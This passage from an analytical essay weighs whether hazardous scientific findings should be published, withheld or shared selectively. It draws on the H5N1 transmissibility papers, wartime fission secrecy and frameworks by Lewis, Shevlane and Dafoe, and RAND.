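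The American government had helped to fund the work. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of independent experts, to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. The board initially recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this recommendation on 20 December 2011.

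The members explained their reasons in January 2012, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They asked whether someone might use the details to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, and unanimously judged that full publication would do more harm than good. They thought announcing the basic result would be enough to alert the world to a natural threat and let it prepare. Their recommendation was not binding, but the journals delayed the papers and the researchers paused their experiments for 60 days.

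In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including some who had worked on the studies and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions under strict security. From a public health perspective, they preferred full disclosure. The details could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and might help vaccine developers.

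The group also concluded that removing the details would not work. The methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. There was also no system for sending the details to public health laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Countries would first have to agree on who should have access, who would run the system and who would be liable if something went wrong. The group thought this would take too long, but accepted that the world might need such a system later.

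The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and the board had received a classified security briefing and new data on the virus. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for and against publication. The majority no longer thought that the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It expected the details to help with surveillance and feared that other countries would cooperate less on influenza if the United States seemed to be withholding health information.

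The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. They were also less hopeful about surveillance. Wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so officials could look for the wrong changes. And existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

The journals published both papers later in 2012. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Dutch government had tried to apply export controls to the work.

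The board's reversal is weaker support for openness than it appears. The majority concluded that these papers were less dangerous than it had thought, not that the world should accept the danger described in January. It still wanted Fouchier to leave out anything that would help someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and transmissible. The lack of a system for restricted sharing also favoured full publication, and both the majority and the dissenters said one was critically needed.

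Similar influenza studies appeared after the pause in research ended in early 2013. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) notes that journal editors had to decide whether to publish such work without clear guidance from the government, and that they usually published it.

### Whether the papers helped surveillance

The findings helped health officials decide to act in 2013, when H5N1 infected 26 people in Cambodia and killed 14. Adam and colleagues report that the CDC quickly sent a team, which found that many patients had strains partly resembling the laboratory viruses. The WHO then coordinated work on a possible vaccine, and the rapid response may have brought it at least a month closer. The CDC also uses such studies in its tool for rating the pandemic risk of influenza viruses.

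The practical benefit was less clear. Even with the month saved, a vaccine would have arrived too late to make much difference to the peak of an epidemic. Investigators later found that the virus had not passed between people, and that the worrying changes had appeared only after the patients became infected. The response was a reasonable precaution, but nobody can show that it prevented a pandemic.

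Later experiments supported one of the dissenters' doubts. The published genetic changes that let the original laboratory viruses spread between ferrets did not have that effect in a more recent strain, so they are a less reliable warning sign in the viruses now circulating. Adam and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the expected benefits had "yet to materialize" while significant risks remained. Risk-benefit studies by the European Union and the United States had been inconclusive.

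The claim about vaccines is also disputed. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) reports that vaccine developers reject it, because they have made many vaccines without knowing the molecular details of how a virus spreads. Like Adam and colleagues' criticisms, this is mainly an objection to doing such experiments. Once the results exist, even a modest benefit could justify publishing them if attackers would learn very little.

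The Cambodian outbreak does not show that full publication was necessary either, because the CDC could have received the details privately. Publication would have helped more than private sharing if it had reached useful laboratories that a restricted list would have missed, especially in countries where H5N1 circulates. This is plausible, given the WHO group's doubts about delivering restricted information to so many places. But the Cambodian response is not evidence for it, because the team that recognised the changes came from the CDC.

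## The case for withholding potent technical detail

A researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, but cannot take it back once it is published. The discoverers of plutonium sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* in early 1941, and the journal printed them in April 1946 with a footnote explaining that the authors had voluntarily withheld them until the end of the war (Ball, 2004, *Out in the open*). By then the US army wanted to release wartime research where this was safe (APS News, 2024). The delay had kept the papers from other physicists for five years. But if the journal had printed them in 1941, nobody could have removed them from German or Soviet libraries.

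Withholding a harmless paper usually slows down some useful work, while publishing a dangerous one could contribute to millions of deaths. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure how hazardous a finding is should usually be more careful, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

Suppose a finding is 90 per cent likely to be harmless. In the other 10 per cent of cases, publishing it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Publishing it would therefore cause 100 deaths on average. If the finding would also save 50 lives through better medicine, publishing it would still mean a net loss of 50 lives on average, even though it would most likely do no harm.

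Now suppose that a year of checking would settle whether the finding is dangerous, but that five of the 50 lives would be lost during the delay. Checking first would save 45 lives in the nine cases out of ten where the finding proves safe, or 40.5 on average, which is better than publishing now or never publishing. The advantage over publishing now would be small if a dangerous finding added only a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, because publishing immediately would then save 40 lives on average.

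The argument is weaker when withholding details could also lead to a catastrophe. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors" in the H5N1 dispute, since restricting the details would hinder both people who wanted to misuse them and people who monitor the wild virus. The effects of withholding details can also become hard to reverse. If programmers had learned early how attackers could exploit the C programming language, they might have made it safer before so much of the world's software depended on it.

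Researchers who withhold technical detail also have to leave others a way to check the hazard. Lewis and colleagues point out that information that clarifies an uncertain hazard is very valuable. The California team delayed such information when it withheld its toxin from other laboratories.

### Findings that are both new and potent

Gregory Lewis, that paper's lead author, proposed a working rule in an online exchange with Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk. The rule is that people should try not to come up with ideas that are both new and potentially dangerous, and should not publish them. Lewis uses "new" to mean new to a poorly informed attacker, so someone who finds a hazard buried in the scientific literature and explains it clearly would break the rule even if every specialist already knew about it.

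In 1946, physicists who submitted a book on nuclear fission to a publisher argued that it contained nothing a physicist could not learn by working through an official American report and the recent literature, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. This was a reasonable defence for nuclear weapons, because only states could build them and states had physicists. Lewis and colleagues accept that hazardous ideas can be shared widely if they are easy to discover and the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones. They consider sharing them riskier when there are many unsophisticated attackers, who might never have worked out the idea themselves.

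Lewis and colleagues judge potency by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be a widely useful technique or a practical skill rather than an experimental result. Information can also be especially dangerous if it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment. A researcher who follows this advice would announce the result and leave out whatever would save an attacker the most work.

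The rule also affects which defences people work on. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers to biosecurity to use well-known historical examples rather than brainstorm new ways of causing harm. They also suggest imagining a virus that kills 99 per cent of the people it infects and resists every current vaccine, without speculating about its biology. Planners can then consider what protective equipment and detection systems the world would need. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that even broad defences need some care, because some technologies for making vaccines quickly could also be misused.

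Broad defences cannot replace every specific warning. In 2006, journalists showed that some companies selling made-to-order DNA did not screen their orders properly. Bakerlee and Alexanian think this disclosure was probably beneficial, though they are unsure. It revealed a specific weakness that the companies could address.

### Public warnings and biological weapons

Attackers can also learn from warnings that contain no technical detail. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, about biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he said the enemy did by repeatedly expressing concern about how simply people could make them. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the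 American defence secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington.

The two men started a programme the following month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain what he needed and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in science, worked in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in late 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but a scientist there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

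Al-Zawahiri's explanation is probably incomplete. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons in the early 1990s, and another article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that the group stepped up its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996. Al-Qaeda may therefore have already wanted such weapons when public warnings drew its attention to germs.

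Japan took the Geneva Protocol as a sign that Western powers thought biological weapons useful, and Lewis and colleagues report that it went on to use such weapons in the Second World War. The Protocol offered no instructions, so the hazard came from the attention Western governments had given the weapons. But a treaty cannot ban a weapon without mentioning it, and Japan's reaction alone does not show that the Protocol was a mistake.

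In the earlier expression, attention raises t, the chance that a capable group tries. Withholding technical detail mainly lowers p₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The al-Qaeda case is good evidence that public warnings can influence t, but the programme failed because of practical obstacles that a warning could not remove.

### The secrecy over nuclear fission

Physicists tried to withhold dangerous detail on a much larger scale just before the Second World War. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Its leader was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share such results only within a few friendly countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found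 the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction because it seemed remote, whereas Szilard thought they should assume it would work and take precautions.

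Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. By March, teams in Paris and New York had found that it releases some. The French team published its result. The New York team asked *Physical Review* to delay its papers, and Szilard and his friends proposed a wider arrangement. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate despite his doubts.

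Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the agreement. They thought a bomb was many years away and that industrial nuclear power would come sooner. They doubted that everyone would respect the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever broke it. A news release had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the main discovery.

On 22 April 1939, French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support research, and the same may have happened in the Soviet Union.

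Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor could work, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that predicted how reactors could produce a new bomb material. Fermi angrily resisted withholding a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor, but agreed after a senior colleague asked him to. In June, *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step in the process Turner had predicted, though its authors had not seen the connection.

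The protests over this paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up voluntary review. Authors sent fission papers to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a small group. He promised to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks, physicists controlled all American publication on fission without government help. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they needed to build their reputations.

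### What the silence delayed and revealed

Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement is probably the best evidence that withholding a detail can matter. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable, so they turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also affected friendly scientists. French researchers who had fled to Britain preferred the rare hydrogen too, and the British followed their lead.

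Germany had other problems besides the missing figure. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian Holloway also mentions the divisions among German physicists and the possibility that their most prominent theorist was not eager to build a bomb. Holloway gives a clearer example of a publication helping a rival programme. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, wondered whether to publish a paper on calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction would need. He published it, and two Soviet physicists relied on it for their own calculation.

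Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so Soviet scientists noticed when papers on it stopped appearing. Ball writes that they soon concluded from this that the Americans were making a bomb. One of the Soviet scientists, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge more nuclear research, but it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

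Spies seem to have influenced the Soviet government more than the silence did. Holloway says that a secret British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but that officials did nothing with it at first. Stalin approved a project in September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work. The project remained fairly small until the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945.

Ball thinks keeping plutonium secret may have been excessive. Its discovery was an obvious next step, and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium. In June 1945, Szilard himself joined other scientists in warning that secrecy about basic science could not protect the United States "for more than a few years". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. A delay of a few years can decide a war, but in peacetime its value depends on how defenders use it.

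Szilard's warnings may have added to the danger too. He and Albert Einstein set off the events that led to the first official American committee on uranium. Bakerlee and Alexanian find it plausible that scientists who raised the alarm about nuclear weapons in the 1940s harmfully accelerated the arms race.

### Turchin and Lewis on public discussion

Turchin would withhold technical information but discuss threats and strategy in public. He argues that defenders need a complete list of dangers to set priorities, while an attacker needs the technical knowledge for only one. Open discussion also attracts funding and lets experts in different fields compare risks. He believes people underestimate biological risks partly because experts discuss them too little. He also thinks there would have been little research on making advanced AI safe if nobody had discussed its dangers publicly.

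Turchin also doubts that serious attackers learn much from public discussion. An idea that an outsider has in a day is probably obvious to specialists, and so much dangerous biology is already public that he thinks it would be hard to make the situation worse. He still advises people to check whether an idea has already been published, consult a respected scientist privately and avoid sensational language.

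Lewis disagrees about the attackers, arguing that a typical terrorist or criminal is "no mastermind" and may pick up an idea that a government scientist would find obvious. Realising that a certain kind of misuse is possible is sometimes harder than carrying it out, and Turchin's policy would then release the most hazardous part, the general idea. Lewis also rejects the claim that the situation can hardly get worse, and cannot imagine anyone being confident enough of it to base a strategy on it.

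Lewis thinks telling the few people who can reduce a risk achieves most of the benefit of public discussion. He says most people deciding which global problems to work on need only a general account of biological risk. Wider discussion may also turn into alarmism and damage relations with the scientists whose cooperation matters.

Turchin replied that this position can look arrogant, since it assumes amateurs have dangerous ideas that a hostile state's scientists lack. His objection is strong when the attacker is a state weapons programme, but Lewis was also concerned about less capable attackers. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish add that biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated, so they may have many ideas that terrorists would miss.

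Crawford and colleagues nevertheless complain that people end discussions by calling something an information hazard, and then cannot explain why without spreading it. They fear that the discussions will move to places with no rules. They also give an example of conversation making research safer. In the early 1970s, a graduate student mentioned her laboratory's plan to use a virus to move genes between organisms. Another scientist who heard about it warned her supervisor of dangers that the laboratory had not fully considered. This example is compatible with Lewis's preference for telling selected people, because the conversation did not need a public audience.

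The al-Qaeda message supports Lewis's claim that general warnings can be hazardous. Turchin's policy is safer when attackers lack practical ability, because extra attempts add little risk if nearly all fail. The policy is hard to apply when a technical result changes strategy. The French neutron estimate of 1939 was a scientific detail, but governments responded to what it implied about the possibility of a bomb.

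### Whether caution would forbid all science

The main objection to withholding is that almost any discovery might slightly increase the risk of catastrophe. Turchin observes that even news of a new defence could help an attacker work around it. A rule against publishing anything that adds risk would therefore prohibit most research, including research on preventing catastrophes. Lewis agrees that almost everything carries some risk and that never discussing anything would be a poor policy.

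A threshold avoids this problem. Lewis and colleagues reserve the high-risk category for information that provides "significant capacity to cause harm over what is already widely available". An ordinary account of how a drug works might help an attacker a little, but it would fall far below that threshold. Researchers could publish it without estimating its risk precisely.

The benefit needed to justify publishing a paper depends on how much the paper raises the chance of a catastrophe. If it adds a one in a trillion chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, the expected loss is 0.00001 lives, and a very small medical benefit outweighs it. If it adds a one in a thousand chance, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, and the benefit must be very large.

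The comparison is harder for people who include future generations. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, a one in a trillion chance of it means an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and almost any paper could again seem too dangerous. But research also helps to protect future generations, and reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save the same expected number of lives. The calculation then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, which may be impossible to estimate.

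A threshold also leaves important choices open, since Lewis and colleagues do not put a number on "significant". Their puzzle comparison suggests another difficulty. Reviewers who judge each paper only by what it adds today would release the hardest piece while other pieces are missing, then stop an easy piece that might complete the puzzle. They therefore also need to consider what others are likely to discover next.

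Experts can also disagree about how much a paper adds. After the 2001 animal-virus study, another group at the same Australian institution said the result was predictable and the team should never have attempted the work. Other experts thought the paper had helped security by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. If the result was predictable, publishing it may have told a capable attacker little, but it could still have given the idea to someone less skilled.

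## The case for weighing each disclosure

The same finding can be dangerous to give one attacker and useless to another. Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, while one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. A biological finding might help a hostile government that has money, equipment and trained staff, but do nothing for a lone terrorist. Defenders vary just as much in what they can do with a finding. People who want to weigh each disclosure therefore look at who would use the information and what they could do with it, rather than adopting openness or secrecy as a general policy.

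This view helps explain an old disagreement among security experts. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while military officers prefer the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argued that each slogan is right in its own setting, because disclosures differ in how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Some information does little for either side, often because everyone can already find it. The hard cases are disclosures that would help both sides a lot, as many people thought the H5N1 papers would. In those cases, defenders want to share the information among themselves but keep it from attackers.

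Defenders can share a secret among themselves only if they can recognise one another. Swire concludes that secrecy suits armed forces because they can verify who their members are and order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when there are many defenders and nobody can order them to act or inform them without also informing attackers. Swire adds that secrecy soon fails if attackers can test a defence easily and often, as they can with a firewall. A biological attacker probably cannot, since each trial takes time and risks discovery, so secrecy about a biological weakness may last longer.

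*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when governments should release information that terrorists could use. Shapiro and Siegel criticise officials who consider only how easily a terrorist could exploit it. In 2005 the American health department tried to block a study of weaknesses in the country's milk supply, although the researchers had told government and industry about the problems months earlier and the remedies were fairly easy. Shapiro and Siegel argue that the department's objection made sense only if the companies had not yet acted, in which case publicity could push them to do so. In their view, governments should often release information when society can make better use of it than terrorists can, though a researcher still needs a way to make that comparison.

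### How a disclosure helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe break the comparison into factors that apply to a whole field or to a single publication. For attackers, they begin with counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it were not published. Attackers may discover it themselves, if they have the expertise and resources, or get it from other attackers, and one capable group can supply many weaker ones. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately ignore the chance that another research team will publish the same result, a disputed choice.

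A publication helps attackers who lack the knowledge only if they can also absorb and apply it. They have to notice the publication and understand it, which depends partly on where it appears and how it is presented. Occasionally it contains everything they need, but in other cases they must fill in what it leaves out, which may take a large investment and much more knowledge.

Knowledge meant for defence can help attackers too. The team behind Grover, the program that writes fake news, also built a detector for such articles. When the team used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to catch until the detector had been trained on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way, which Shevlane and Dafoe see as a reason not to make such a tool freely available.

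Together, these factors imply that attackers gain most if they can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Less capable attackers cannot apply the knowledge, while more capable ones would probably have found it anyway. The invented figures below show how large the difference can be. The last column gives the expected number of extra successes if every attacker in the group tries once.

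| Attackers | Number | Chance of success without the paper | Chance with the paper | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Trained, but unable to make the discovery | 100 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 |
| Expert | 10 | 20% | 21% | 0.1 |

The trained group accounts for about nine-tenths of the extra successes, although each expert remains far more dangerous than any other attacker. A reviewer who considered only expert government programmes would conclude that the paper adds almost no risk. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this mistake and recommend considering all possible attackers.

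What the researcher releases also affects which group gains most. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even expert attackers learn something from the paper. If the paper comes with a tool that needs little skill, unskilled attackers gain as well. Suppose such a tool gave each of the 1,000 unskilled attackers in the table a 1 per cent chance of success. They would add ten extra successes, about five times as many as the trained group. Publishing the paper without the tool would avoid most of the added risk, at least until somebody else built one.

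### How a disclosure helps defenders

A publication can give defenders a technical insight or alert them to a problem, but it helps them less if they would soon have learned the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think an alert is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones attackers could use, and redundant when there is a single, obvious way to misuse a technology. They also note that the people who must prepare a defence are sometimes the ones most likely to discover the insight themselves, as when a large technology company employs many AI researchers.

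Defenders also have to understand the information and put people to work on a remedy. Publication can greatly increase the number of people looking for one. In an example from Shapiro and Siegel, an American government institute posted performance figures for fingerprint readers online. Two outside researchers used the figures to find a weakness in the system that screens visitors at the border. They also found a fix that would work even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated, and the government began to adopt a version of it.

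Some weaknesses have no good remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness, whether defenders can detect an attack in time, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. They describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. Such an attack exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect a false voice, but companies would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones.

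Even a good remedy has to reach the people who need it, which is harder with locks and vaccines than with software. Shapiro and Siegel add that companies may lack a reason to act. The owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for repairs after an attack, but not for all the medical care and lost business in the surrounding area, and so spends too little on protection. Public reports about weak security at American nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A confidential warning would have created less pressure, so public disclosure has an advantage when those responsible for a defence are reluctant to pay for it.

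The researcher then repeats this comparison for each possible form of release. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can improve the balance by preparing defensive tools and publishing those first or more widely. They also advise considering the methods likely to follow from a paper, as well as the paper itself. When OpenAI held back part of GPT-2, some critics objected that its text was too hard to control for organised disinformation, but later models soon began to remove that limitation.

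Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage, and that AI may increase it. Findings about a whole field are a useful starting point, but an individual disclosure can favour defenders, as publishing the toxin sequence probably would have.

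### Accidents, wars and other benefits

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. A laboratory with poor safety standards could also start an outbreak by accident while using a published method for a good purpose. Shevlane and Dafoe think their factors would still help here, with careless users in place of attackers. One difference is that researchers can sometimes delay publication until they have made the technology itself safer.

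They also leave out structural effects, meaning harm that comes from a technology's spread rather than any particular misuse. Their examples are military instability and unemployment. The spread of nuclear weapons, for instance, could make rival governments more suspicious of one another, but could also deter them from attacking for fear of retaliation.

Accidents and military instability are serious omissions from a test based on global catastrophe. A pandemic that starts by accident can kill as many people as a deliberate one. A researcher who wants the full marginal risk therefore has to estimate the risks from accidents and instability separately and add them to the risk from misuse.

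Shevlane and Dafoe exclude benefits such as economic growth and closer public oversight of research. Those benefits belong in the later decision about whether the added risk is acceptable.

### The criteria of Lewis and colleagues

Lewis and colleagues focus on the information itself and what it would add to a dangerous project. Their criteria are meant for biologists who have to judge work that falls outside the official lists. One criterion is how much capacity for harm the information adds to what is already available. Another is how hard the information, which they compare to a puzzle piece, is to discover.

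If the hardest part of building a weapon is acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing, a detailed guide to a technique could be more hazardous than the result that made the paper newsworthy. A researcher might then be able to publish the result without the guide.

Another criterion is whether the information supplies something the attackers lack. A cheaper method hardly matters to a wealthy government, but it might have helped al-Qaeda's poorly funded programme more than a new scientific idea. Reviewers therefore need to know what is holding the likely attackers back, as well as what the paper contains.

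Lewis and colleagues want researchers to consider a disclosure's future hazard as well as its present one. The hazard may rise when a technique needed for misuse gets cheaper, or fall when others develop an effective treatment.

Lewis and colleagues then recommend the form of release that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. One of them, Piers Millett, later applied similar reasoning to the tools that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Millett's *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) argues against publicizing a flaw in such a tool before a repair exists, and against giving the tool's maker an impossible deadline. A realistic deadline could keep the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely.

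### RAND's forms and scores

Atanda and colleagues turned this kind of judgement into a procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological risks and emerging technologies. The procedure has 26 questions, divided between two forms.

The lead researcher completes the first form while proposing a project. The form has ten questions and usually takes less than 30 minutes. The researcher first states whether the project is likely to reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. If so, the researcher describes the information, the possible harm, who might cause it and how severe it could be. The researcher also proposes precautions and a plan for sharing the results. A separate part of the form covers benefits, including those unrelated to preventing misuse.

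Once a project has approval, the team fills in the second form, which has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team has to finish it within eight weeks of starting work and no later than the project's midpoint. By then the researchers should have a better idea of what they will find. They complete both forms again before publication so that managers can check for unexpected hazards. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* also describes a move toward earlier review in the oversight of risky laboratory research, from experts assessing finished work to reviews of risks and benefits near the start.

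Four questions on the second form concern likelihood, and the team scores each from 1, almost no chance, to 5, almost certain. Four more concern consequences, scored from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. The team averages each set and derives an "anchored" score from each average. The two anchored scores determine a cell in a five-by-five matrix, which places the information in one of four risk groups:

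| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous material such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not carry out the research |

Atanda and colleagues give the example of a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2. It falls in the intermediate group, so the team would publish the results but leave out the methods and any sensitive datasets.

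The likelihood scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by ODNI, the office that oversees America's intelligence agencies. Atanda and colleagues turn its seven ranges of probability into five scores by combining the lowest two and the highest two. A score of 3 therefore means a probability of 45 to 55 per cent, and a score of 1 means 20 per cent or less. The study in the example has a roughly even chance of causing harm one level above negligible. Almost any paper that might contribute to a global catastrophe would get a likelihood score of 1.

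The actions in the matrix are a starting point that managers can change. They also read the written answers about risks and benefits, and can ask independent experts for advice.

### Whether people weigh disclosures well

RAND's process first depends on researchers recognising a hazard in their own work. Most of the life scientists who answered a survey for *Unmet Expectations* thought less than once a year about the risks of releasing information, and most had received no formal instruction on the subject. Most also believed that their work had little potential for harm. They may be right, but people who rarely think about a risk are in a poor position to know. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) also warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work could be misused. RAND's managers can question a mistaken "no"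 only if they notice the mistake.

Researchers who recognise a hazard may still do nothing about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that attack computer systems and found that 57 per cent acknowledged the potential for misuse but only 15 per cent reported countermeasures. The share that took countermeasures may be higher, because some teams may have withheld their code as a precaution without saying so. RAND's approach could help because it assigns an action to every risk group above the lowest.

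Reviewers can also reach different answers because they tolerate different amounts of risk. At the 2025 National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that the most cautious reviewers tend to have too much influence, since authors may keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. He wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured way to discuss which hazards are significant. Scores could help two reviewers who disagree about an outcome see whether they disagree about its likelihood or its consequences.

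Publishers can review each paper without blocking many of them. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine papers that raise concerns about misuse. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors to make changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds. This is encouraging for people who fear that review leads to censorship, but it is weaker evidence that review improves security, because the society might have accepted papers it should have refused.

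### One finding assessed in three ways

Suppose a university team discovers a cheaper way to carry out a laboratory process. Drug makers could use it to reduce the cost of common medicines. The process is also one of several steps towards a weapon that could cause a global catastrophe. A few governments can already carry out the process with an expensive older method. Everyone else faces a greater obstacle at a different step, but specialists expect that step to become easier in about five years. The new method would also help create a test that detects such an attack early, and three known laboratories could develop the test in two years.

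Using Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the team would find that publication gives little to governments, which can already carry out the process, or to unskilled attackers, who could not use the method. The main concern is groups with trained staff but modest funds. The three laboratories need the method to develop the test, but publishing it to everyone else would not speed up the test's development much. Hospitals in many countries would then have to adopt the test, and even then it could limit an outbreak but not prevent the attack. Full publication would give attackers the method at least two years before anyone had the test. The team would do better to announce the result and send the method privately to the three laboratories.

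The criteria of Lewis and colleagues lead to a similar release. The method is hazardous because someone who has it needs less money. The immediate danger is limited because another step is harder, but a method published today would still be available in five years, when that step may no longer stop people. Sharing the method privately with the three laboratories gives defenders the greatest advantage.

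The team might still disagree later about when to publish the method. Defenders will be better prepared once hospitals have the test, which is a reason to release more. But if the harder step has become easy by then, the method will also be more useful to attackers, and the team may do better to wait. It would have to compare the two changes, so it could not simply promise to publish when the test is ready.

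Under RAND's process, the team would report both the hazard and the benefit of cheaper medicines on the first form. Suppose it later estimates that publishing the method would add a 0.1 per cent chance of a global catastrophe. The likelihood score would be 1 and the consequence score 5. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that very unlikely but severe cases can fall in the intermediate group. The team would then publish the result without the method, as the other two approaches suggest. The standard action for that group does not include sending the method to the three laboratories, so the managers would have to add that step.

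The approaches diverge more if someone publishes a solution to the harder step. The cheap method might then be the last thing a trained group needs. It would count as much more hazardous under Lewis and colleagues' criteria, and under Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether the publication is sufficient for an attack. But even if the added chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the likelihood score would still be 1. The managers would notice the hundredfold increase only from the written answers or a direct calculation.

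A quick and complete remedy would move all three assessments towards publication. Shevlane and Dafoe would count it as an effective solution that defenders can distribute, and Lewis and colleagues would expect defenders to gain more from the release. RAND's consequence score could fall, because the second form includes questions about preventing misuse and detecting it early. The team might then publish everything after a short delay, as programmers do with software flaws.

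The cheaper medicines could also change the decision. At the original estimate of 0.1 per cent, a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people means 10,000 expected deaths. If the medicines would save 20,000 lives, full publication would save more lives on average than permanent secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework excludes these lives, while RAND's managers would consider them. The team could also license the method to established drug makers under managed access. If this saved 15,000 of the 20,000 lives and added a tenth as much risk, the expected net gain would be 14,000 lives, compared with 10,000 from full publication.

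## The case for restricting only a narrow tier

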